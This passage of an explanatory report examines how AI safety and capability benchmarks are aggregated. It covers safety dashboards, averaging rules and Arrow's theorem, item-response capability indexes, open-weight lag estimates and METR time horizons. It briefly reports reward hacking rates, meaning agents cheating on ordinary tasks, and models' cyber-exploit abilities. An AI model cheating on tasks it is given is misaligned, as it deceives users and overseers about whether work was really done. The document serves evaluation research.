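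The researchers score a model's answers to four rewritten versions of each item and to a simulated workplace scenario built around the same request. They exclude its answer to the published version because the model may have seen that version in training. The dashboard's average view uses all the scored answers, while its worst-case view averages only the lowest score from each item. Switching from the average to the worst-case view lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

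The worst-case view separates models whose failures are scattered across items from models whose failures are concentrated in a few. On a test of two items with five scored versions each, a model that fails one version of each item and a model that fails two versions of one item both average 80. In the worst-case view, the first scores 0 and the second scores 50. Neither the average nor the worst-case view gives extra weight to a model's weakest domain, though, and the published overall scores match a plain average of the four domain scores.

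Emmerson and colleagues checked parts of this process against human judgement. Their two AI graders agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.78 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect). A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items preserved the original harm, and results were worst for manipulation.

That weakness matters for comparisons between domains. The dashboard converts scores into grades from F- to A+ using the same bands in every domain, and its makers describe the grades as absolute measures. Anthropic's models got an A- for CBRN weapons and a C+ for manipulation, and seven of the nine developers had their lowest score in manipulation. Current models may be worse at avoiding manipulation, but it may also be that the manipulation items are harder or that the rewriting changed them more.

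### The capability slider

Users of the dashboard can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The combined score is

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

where $s$ is the safety score, $c$ is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and $w$ is the slider setting. At $w=0$ only safety counts, and at $w=1$ only lack of capability does. The table shows two invented models, a safe and capable one (X) and a less safe, much weaker one (Y).

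| Slider setting | X ($s=90$, $c=70$) | Y ($s=60$, $c=20$) |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 90 | 60 |
| $w=0.25$ | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| $w=0.5$ | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| $w=1$ | 30 | 80 |

The two scores are equal when $(90/60)^{1-w} = (80/30)^{w}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$w = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 1.5 + \ln (8/3)} \approx 0.29$$

so X leads below that setting and Y leads above it. No test result can show which side of 0.29 is right.

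The crossing point also depends on how hard the capability tests are. Suppose Artificial Analysis replaced some easy tests with harder ones, and the capability scores fell from 70 to 50 for X and from 20 to 10 for Y. The models would not have changed, but the crossing point would move to about 0.41. With the slider still at 0.35, Y's lead of 66.4 to 61.3 would become a lead for X of 73.3 to 69.1. Such revisions happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists many tests that the firm now classes as legacy.

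The current tests on that page cover knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, but none is a test of misuse. Coding skill is more relevant to cyberattacks than to helping someone grow a virus, yet a model has only one value of $c$ for all domains.

A deeper problem is that the formula gives a low score to a model that is either very capable or very unsafe, while misuse normally requires both ability and willingness. At $w=0.5$, a model with perfect safety and near-maximal capability ($s=100$, $c=99$) scores 10. So does a model that complies with almost everything but can do nothing ($s=1$, $c=0$). Multiplying capability by the safety shortfall, $c \times (100-s)$, would put the risk at zero for both. The formula can be defended because safety tests are imperfect, so a very capable model deserves some suspicion even when it passes them all. On that reading, $w$ represents the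 user's distrust of the safety tests, which is not obvious from a slider labelled as a capability weight.

### Separate percentages on the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each model's results separately for 17 benchmarks across nine risk areas. These are three of the newest model reports, from November 2026. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
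|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gemini 4 Neon has a higher percentage for reward hacking than for biological misuse, but the two figures count different events. The biological figure is the chance that a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon gets past the safeguards, and the chemical figure is defined the same way. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. This cheating can affect any user who hands over a routine job, whereas biological misuse involves a person with bad intentions.

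To compare totals, a reader would need to know how often each situation arises. Suppose that each day people gave the model a million ordinary tasks and made 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. At the percentages in the table, the model would cheat 80,000 times and its biological safeguards would fail about six times. These counts don't measure severity. Most of the cheating might be trivial, while one of the six answers could contribute to a catastrophe.

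The average over scenarios also doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 8% rate as a model that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. The first model has a narrow fault that its developer may be able to fix, while the second is unpredictable in every scenario.

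Models can still be ranked overall when hazards are reported separately. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest figure in all three columns and Gemini 4 Neon has the highest, so any index that treats lower figures as better would rank the three models in the same order on these hazards, whatever its weights. The weights can change the order when one model is better on biology and another is better on reward hacking.

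### What each way of averaging assumes

Two invented models with safety scores in two domains show how much the averaging rule can matter.

| Safety scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An arithmetic mean lets a point gained in one domain fully offset a point lost in another. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether good performance on one task should make up for bad performance on another. It also notes that averaging assumes the metrics are of the same kind, which is often untrue of popular language benchmarks.

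The geometric mean (for two scores, the square root of their product) responds to proportional changes, so halving one score cancels out doubling the other. A very low score therefore lowers the index sharply, and a zero in one domain makes the whole index zero. With the minimum, a high score in one domain can't compensate for a low score in another. This suits someone who thinks a model is only as safe as its weakest domain, but improvement in other domains doesn't raise the index, so a model with scores of 10 and 90 ties with one that has 10 and 10.

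The rule used to combine scores can change the rankings. On the EU Code dashboard, xAI is third with 59.6, ahead of the Chinese developer Z.ai with 59.3. If the dashboard used the geometric mean of the four domain scores, Z.ai would be ahead of xAI by 58.9 to 58.4, because xAI scores only 41.4 for manipulation. Z.ai would also be ahead if the dashboard used each developer's lowest domain score, by 48.1 to 41.4.

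Each rule also depends on a different property of the scales. Adding the same number of points to every model's score in a domain doesn't change the order under an arithmetic mean, but changing the domain's unit can. For example, xAI's lead comes mostly from cyber offence, where it is ahead by 10.1 points. If the cyber test had twice as many items and every model passed all the new ones, that gap would halve, and Z.ai would move ahead by about one point overall. Under a geometric mean, doubling every model's cyber score doesn't change the order, but adding points to every score can, so the scales need a true zero. The minimum has the strictest requirements because it directly compares scores from different domains.

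There is still an argument for the arithmetic mean, which is that harms from different sources add up. If each score were a failure rate, the total expected harm would be a weighted sum of the scores. Each weight would be how often people create the dangerous situation multiplied by how much damage a failure does. Equal weights would be correct only if this product were the same in every domain. Suppose the damage at stake in biology is 100 times as large as in cyber offence. A model with 90 in cyber and 10 in biology then has a weighted score of about 11, and one with the scores reversed has about 89.

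### Weights and values

Choosing a weight is partly a factual question about how likely and how severe each harm is. But people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of mass death against frequent fraud, or harm to a firm's customers against harm to strangers.

Different domain weights could reverse the order of Meta and DeepSeek on the dashboard. Meta leads by 33.9 to 31.6 on the plain average. Its models score better on CBRN weapons and cyber offence, while DeepSeek's score better on loss of control and manipulation. These last two domains make up half of the average, and DeepSeek would lead if they made up more than about two-thirds. A reader who worries most about losing control of AI systems could reasonably choose such weights.

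Index makers can also set weights without meaning to. If they average over benchmarks instead of domains, a domain with eight of 19 benchmarks counts for 42% of the total just because researchers have written more tests for it. Rofin and colleagues offer, as one option, grouping related tasks and giving each group the same total weight.

Even whether a skill gets a positive or negative weight in a combined score can depend on the reader. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Cyber Index, which measures how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities. A high score is good for a company that wants to defend its systems. But finding a vulnerability is also an early step in many attacks, so an analyst of misuse might give the same skill a negative weight.

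### Arrow's theorem

Someone who distrusts the units could discard the scores and keep only the order of the models on each test. Combining the tests then resembles an election in which each test is a voter and each model is a candidate. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have all of a few properties that seem reasonable. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate his conditions for benchmarks:

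- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete overall ranking that doesn't contradict itself.
- If every test ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test always determines the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, and not on where any other model is placed.

With at least three models and two tests, no method meets all five conditions.

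Combining test rankings by majority vote can fail to identify a best model. Suppose the cyber test ranks three models A, B, C, the biology test ranks them B, C, A, and the loss-of-control test ranks them C, A, B. A ranks above B on two of the three tests, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two. Each model therefore loses to another by majority vote, so there is no best model.

Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in real data. They used results from HELM MMLU, which covers exam questions in 57 subjects, and ranked models by accuracy, speed and answer length. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They searched through sets of three measures and found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

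Averaging each model's rank avoids circular rankings but breaks the last of Arrow's conditions, that the order of two models shouldn't depend on a third. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. A safety index built on average ranks could therefore reverse the order of two models because an irrelevant third was released.

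An arithmetic mean of the scores doesn't have this fault, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. Rofin and colleagues added systems one at a time to GLUE, a language benchmark. The order under the mean never changed, while the order under the Borda count, a rank-based rule, changed about eight times per run. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which covers methods that use rankings alone. The mean avoids the problem by using the sizes of the gaps between scores, which requires an exchange rate between a point in cyber and a point in biology. Anyone who rejects every such exchange rate can use only the rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

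Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to multi-task benchmarks and, as Gordienko and colleagues recount, highlighted a trade-off between diversity and stability. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and stable if irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, don't affect the ranking. A safety index covers many hazards because models may do well on some and badly on others, but those differences make the combined ranking less stable.

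*Beyond Arrow* responds to this pessimism by arguing that the first condition is too strict, since real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings. The paper describes three patterns, and if the rankings fit any one of them, a majority vote gives a consistent overall order. In the *single-peaked* pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every test, performance rises to one peak and then falls. In the *group-separable* pattern, any set of models can be split into two parts so that every test ranks one part entirely above the other, though which part ranks higher may vary by test. The *distance-restricted* pattern limits how far the rankings may differ. In the HELM MMLU data, the rankings were single-peaked across all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%).

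### Could cyber and biology tests meet the conditions?

Two tests are too few for a vote, because every disagreement between them is a tie. A vote becomes possible with more domains, and the EU Code dashboard provides a small trial. Anthropic came first in all four of its domains, so it can't be part of a circle. The other eight developers fit the single-peaked pattern when listed in the order below, with the peak in each column in bold.

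| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 |
| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| xAI | 65.4 | **71.2** | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| OpenAI | **82.4** | 67.9 | 64.4 | **55.4** |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | **65.0** | 48.1 |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 |

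A majority vote over the four domains therefore produces no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second. xAI and Z.ai tie for third, since each beats the other in two domains. Google comes next, then Alibaba, then Meta and DeepSeek in a tie, and then Mistral. This order is close to the published one, but it lacks the two narrow leads that depend on the choice of average or weights.

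Scores on tests of this kind could plausibly agree across domains, because a developer that trains its models to refuse harmful requests probably improves their behaviour in several domains at once. Tests of dangerous capabilities may also agree, because a generally stronger model tends to do better at both hacking and biology.

Other sets of tests are less likely to fit the pattern. One developer might put most of its effort into biological safeguards and another into cyber safeguards. An index that mixes capability with safeguards combines measures that can move in opposite directions, as accuracy and speed can in the HELM data. The trial above used averages for nine developers, all from one set of tests. Individual models vary more than these averages, and each added domain is another chance for the pattern to fail. Index makers can check for the pattern before publishing, with almost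 no extra work once they have the scores.

Passing the check would justify only a ranking of the models. A majority vote doesn't account for how far apart the models are, and it gives a domain with catastrophic potential the same weight as any other.

### The case for a single number

The strongest practical argument for a single number is that a fixed index limits developers' ability to quote their best results and leave out the rest. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wrote in *HELM Safety* that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of safety tests. They cited a survey of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. To address this, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

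But most of that protection comes from the fixed list of tests, not from merging the results. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on new releases itself and publishes every result, so developers can't hide a bad one there either. Developers can also choose which index to quote when there are several. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an Alignment Index that gives DeepSeek V3.2 a score of 73 and a B, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same group's dashboard for the EU Code, DeepSeek's models have 31.6 and a D, and Google's have 50.9 and a C. The two indexes don't contradict each other, because they use different tests and rules and the dashboard scores developers instead of single models. But a buyer who saw only the first would have a very different impression of how DeepSeek compares with Google than one who saw only the second.

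A fixed list also gives developers a clear target. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how the company trained NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models to be safer in four risk areas from a taxonomy that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October. Scale AI makes FORTRESS, the basis of one part of the Artificial Analysis index, and both Scale AI and NVIDIA are among the index's partners. Nothing indicates that Scale AI trained the models on the test questions, and the makers of an index hope that developers will make models safer in the areas it covers. But hazards outside the index may get less attention, and close ties between test makers and model makers are a reason to keep some questions private.

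People can understand what a single score means without knowing what it leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the displayed score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and the true figures would, if anything, be lower, because people can overestimate how well they understand something.

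A single safety score is most useful to buyers when it covers the hazards they worry about. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports overall safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Harder privacy questions may explain part of that gap. Even so, a clinic that handles patient records would learn little from an overall score in which good results on misinformation offset poor ones on privacy. The Artificial Analysis index would not help the clinic either, because it does not currently cover data privacy. A buyer can use a single score to shorten a list of 50 models to five, then check the scores for the hazards that matter in its own work.

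A single score may also be statistically inadequate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A strict but untruthful model and a truthful but permissive one could therefore have the same average. The researchers also found that benchmarks duplicate one another, so an index that averages several refusal tests gives strictness extra weight, even if its makers believe they have weighted every hazard equally.

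## Capability indexes built from many benchmarks

Safety indexes average scores, which works best when every model has taken the same tests. Averaging also gives a point on an easy test the same value as a point on a hard one. Designers of school examinations faced a similar problem with students who had sat different papers, and they developed a statistical method for placing everyone on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, uses it for biology alone in its Bio Capabilities Index. Such an index can compare models that never took the same test, but its scores measure ability, and the method does not convert them into estimates of danger.

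### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method, known as item response theory, gives each model $m$ one number, its ability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets two, a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in a logistic curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. As its ability rises above the difficulty, the expected score climbs towards 100% at a rate set by the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

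| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near 145, but models far above that level all score near 100% and models far below it all score near 0%. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of ability.

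Analysts know only the scores, so they use a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce those scores most closely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so a plain average would have compared models on very different sets of tests. Epoch AI's current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model's ability. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the curve is most informative.

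### Linking two tests that share no model

In this invented example, model A took an easy test, model B took a hard one, and both took a third test that links the other two.

| | Easy test | Bridge test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 73% | 27% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every slope be 1. (Estimating the slopes as well would take more models.) Turning the formula around gives

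$$C_m - D_b = \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

which is about 1 for a score of 73% and about −1 for 27%. Model A's ability is therefore one unit above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the bridge test, so the bridge test is two units harder than the easy one. By the same reasoning from model B's scores, the hard test is two units harder than the bridge test, and so four units harder than the easy test. Model B is two units more able than model A. The curve also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for B on the easy test and 5% for A on the hard one.

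The comparison depends on the bridge test. If model A had scored 38% on it instead of 27%, the estimated gap between the models would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. On a test with 40 tasks, chance alone could cause that 11-point difference in score. The comparison can also be wrong if the bridge test measures a different ability from the other tests. For example, if it used images and model A handled images badly, the fit would overestimate the bridge test's difficulty and therefore model B's ability.

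Large data sets spread this danger over many links, but parts of them can still have few. Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so few links connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

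The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Multiplying them all by ten also changes no predicted score if the analyst divides every slope by ten. The analyst therefore has to choose where zero is and how large a unit is, because the data don't determine either.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI now anchors the scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If models A and B in the example were the anchors, the easy, bridge and hard tests would have difficulties of 120, 140 and 160, every slope would be 0.1, and the predicted scores would stay the same.

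The ECI, like the Celsius scale, has no true zero, so a 15% higher score for GPT-5 than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more able. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring differences against the gap between two familiar models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is better than GPT-4 by about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump".

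Later work has used such differences in two ways. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how outdated the models in academic studies of AI are. The median study tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 studies that stated their test dates, which therefore didn't have to be estimated, the median was only 3.52 points. Ho and colleagues compared rates of progress on the scale. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The second rate is nearly twice the first, whatever unit is used. However, when the researchers tested their detection method on simulated data without any acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

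Epoch AI says that a ten-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is partly a convention, as it was for the win records in *Basic Measurement Theory*. If an analyst replaces each ability $C$ with $c=e^{C}$ and each difficulty $D$ with $d=e^{D}$, the curve becomes $c^{\alpha}/(c^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha})$ and predicts the same scores, but equal gaps on the old scale become equal ratios on the new one.

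### Does one ability drive all the scores?

Linking assumes that a single number describes each model's ability across all tests. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case" but assume it for simplicity.

The fit is a fairly good approximation. On a measure where 1 is perfect, agreement between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. This is a lenient check, because the same scores went into the fit.

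*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which uses different data, provides a better comparison. It computes its own capability scores from 923,158 records of AI agents attempting tasks from 30 benchmarks. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is high, but if abilities follow a bell curve, the two scales would still order roughly one pair of models in six differently. The scales also aren't fully independent, since both include SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. The result is good evidence that a general ranking can be reproduced, but weaker evidence that one ability lies behind it, because two indexes can also produce similar rankings if each averages a similar mixture of several abilities.

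The errors in the ECI's predictions follow a pattern that a single ability can't explain. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

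*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) tested the assumption more formally on over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It compared six structures by how well each predicted held-back answers, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A structure with a single general ability scored 0.90. A *bifactor* structure, in which each answer depends on a general ability plus one specific to the benchmark, scored 0.95. Six separate abilities with no general one also scored 0.95, but that structure explained the correlations between answers less well. The results suggest that models do have a general ability, but that their answers also depend on abilities specific to each benchmark.

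Hardy and colleagues warn that the same total score can combine general ability, benchmark-specific ability and flaws in the tests in unknown proportions. The algebra behind this is short. If a model's result on benchmark $k$ is its general ability $g$ plus a specific ability $f_k$, its total over $n$ benchmarks is

$$T = ng + \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k$$

The total $T$ stays the same when one specific ability rises and another falls by the same amount, so nobody can recover the profile of abilities from $T$ alone.

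Many models on that leaderboard are variants of a few originals, and most are much weaker than the leading commercial models, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading ones. But the problem is more serious for assessing danger than for choosing an assistant. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. This could happen with a model built for designing proteins.

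### An index for one domain

A narrower index needs a weaker assumption, because two biology tests are more likely to draw on the same ability than a biology test and a coding test. SecureBio introduced its Bio Capabilities Index as part of a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. The dashboard's tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, which concerns practical laboratory know-how, and ABC-Bench, which tests AI agents.

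SecureBio also tests all models under identical configurations, while many of the scores in Epoch AI's ECI come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. A gap between two models on the biology index is therefore less likely to come from unequal test conditions. SecureBio reports the strength of safeguards separately, so readers don't have to work out whether a low capability score reflects inability or refusal. The index doesn't address how well success on these tests predicts real biological harm.

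Saturation limits a single-domain index sooner than a general one, because there are fewer harder tests to replace the saturated ones. SecureBio reports that leading models have already surpassed its human-expert baselines. Near the top of the curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large and very uncertain difference in ability. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of ability, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.7.

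Transcripts of how models solve tasks may help compare the models when benchmark scores are no longer useful for this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of transcripts of correct solutions, then used their verdicts to estimate each model's ability on harder tasks. The estimates had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was less reliable when new kinds of models appeared, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

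A single-domain index can also measure only part of its domain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced a Cyber ECI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured how well models exploit known software weaknesses. There were no unsaturated benchmarks for finding weaknesses in source code, which an attacker also has to do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend on this index, but Epoch AI was much less certain how much the model had improved at finding weaknesses. When Mythos Preview examined the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

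### Ten points in biology and ten in cyber

Suppose the makers of a biology index and a cyber index both set the same older model at 130 and the same newer model at 150. On typical biology tests, the older model scores 50% and the newer one 62%. On hacking tests, they score 20% and 80%. Both improvements appear as 20 points because the index makers fixed the two models' scores in advance. Ten points on either index is half the gap between these two models in that domain, and the gap in ability can be much larger in one domain than in the other.

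Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its indexes for mathematics, software and cyber all rise at the same overall pace as the general index because of how Epoch AI scales them, so they can't show which field has progressed faster over the long run. They can show whether a model is unusually good in one field. For example, a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

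Fitting all the biology and cyber tests together would give them a common unit. For the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI does something similar. Epoch now fits 34 cyber benchmarks jointly with the general collection, then re-estimates each model's ability from its cyber scores alone. But a joint fit measures whatever ability helps models on both kinds of test, which is general ability. The result also depends on the mix of tests, as an average over benchmarks does. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

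The difficulties in a joint fit also don't measure danger, since a test that models find easy might still cover the last obstacle to making a weapon. Epoch AI warns that the things people care about may not increase linearly with the ECI. In one domain, harm might hardly change between ECI scores of 130 and 145, then jump at 146, when a beginner can complete an attack without help. In another, it might rise steadily from 120. We can't tell from the test scores which pattern a domain follows.

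### Months behind the frontier

A lag in months seems to avoid the problem of arbitrary units. To calculate one, an analyst finds the date when the best closed models reached an open-weight model's score, then measures the time from that date to the open-weight model's release. The lag depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if Epoch AI squared every value on its index. It is also measured in the same unit for biology and cyber.

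Several groups published such lags in 2026. Epoch AI calculated one for general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists another for a test of furniture assembly. For cyber, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index, while the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis.

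| Published in 2026 | By | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General ECI, average since January | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| October | Lee and Barry | Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
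| December | Raschka | General scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December | Raschka | General scores, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Open-weight models appear to be twice as far behind on cyber as they are overall, and part of that difference may be real. Epoch AI's own figures also show a longer lag on cyber (six to seven months) than in general (four months), though they were produced five months apart. But Lee and Barry's October figure and Raschka's December figure also cover different models and different tests. Raschka's lag nearly doubles when Ergo, the best American open-weight model, replaces the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag on the furniture test is about the same as on cyber, so a longer lag on a specialised test may have little to do with hacking.

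Public benchmarks probably make open models' lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

Because new models are released at intervals, the rule for matching dates can matter as much as the data. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 in January and a new one scores 70 in April. An open-weight model then scores 62 in June. It is five months behind if the analyst counts from the last closed record it has matched, but two months behind if the count starts from the first closed model with a higher score.

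Estimates in months can also have wide margins. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. (This estimate measures distance from a trend line, so unlike a simple lag, it depends on the spacing of the scale.) Projections of the lag are also uncertain. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) half-jokingly extended a line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero around December 3. On that day, Raschka put the lag at 93 days.

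Open-weight models' lag behind closed models can shorten without the gap in ability narrowing. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May corresponded to eight ECI points, or two points a month. If closed models began to improve at four points a month and open-weight models stayed eight points behind, the lag would fall to two months.

Lags are most useful for estimating how much warning time defenders have to plan. If the lag of six to seven months on cyber holds, a hacking ability that first appeared in closed models in October 2026 should reach downloadable models around April or May 2027. Some domains need more warning than others. Six months may be enough to patch a known software flaw, but it is short for developing and distributing a vaccine.

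A lag also doesn't show what the trailing model can already do. GLM-5.3, the model that Lee and Barry placed six to seven months behind, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly \$1,000 each, according to another study on Epoch AI's list. The lag doesn't account for safeguards either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Someone seeking help with an attack may find an older model that doesn't refuse more useful than a newer one that does.

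## Human working time as a common unit

Points on a capability index have no fixed size, and a lag in months only shows how far one model trails another. Hours of skilled human work look more promising as a common unit, because people can time hacking exercises, programming jobs and mathematics problems alike. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built a measure on this idea, which is the main attempt to give scores from different domains a natural unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. This puts tasks from different domains on one scale of length, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are, and even within a domain the figure depends heavily on how testers run the test.

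### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates. It then runs each model on every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

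$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The capability indexes use the same curve, but with an estimated difficulty instead of human time. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The slope $\beta$ averaged roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

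A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, and METR thinks the times probably overstate how long someone familiar with the work would need.

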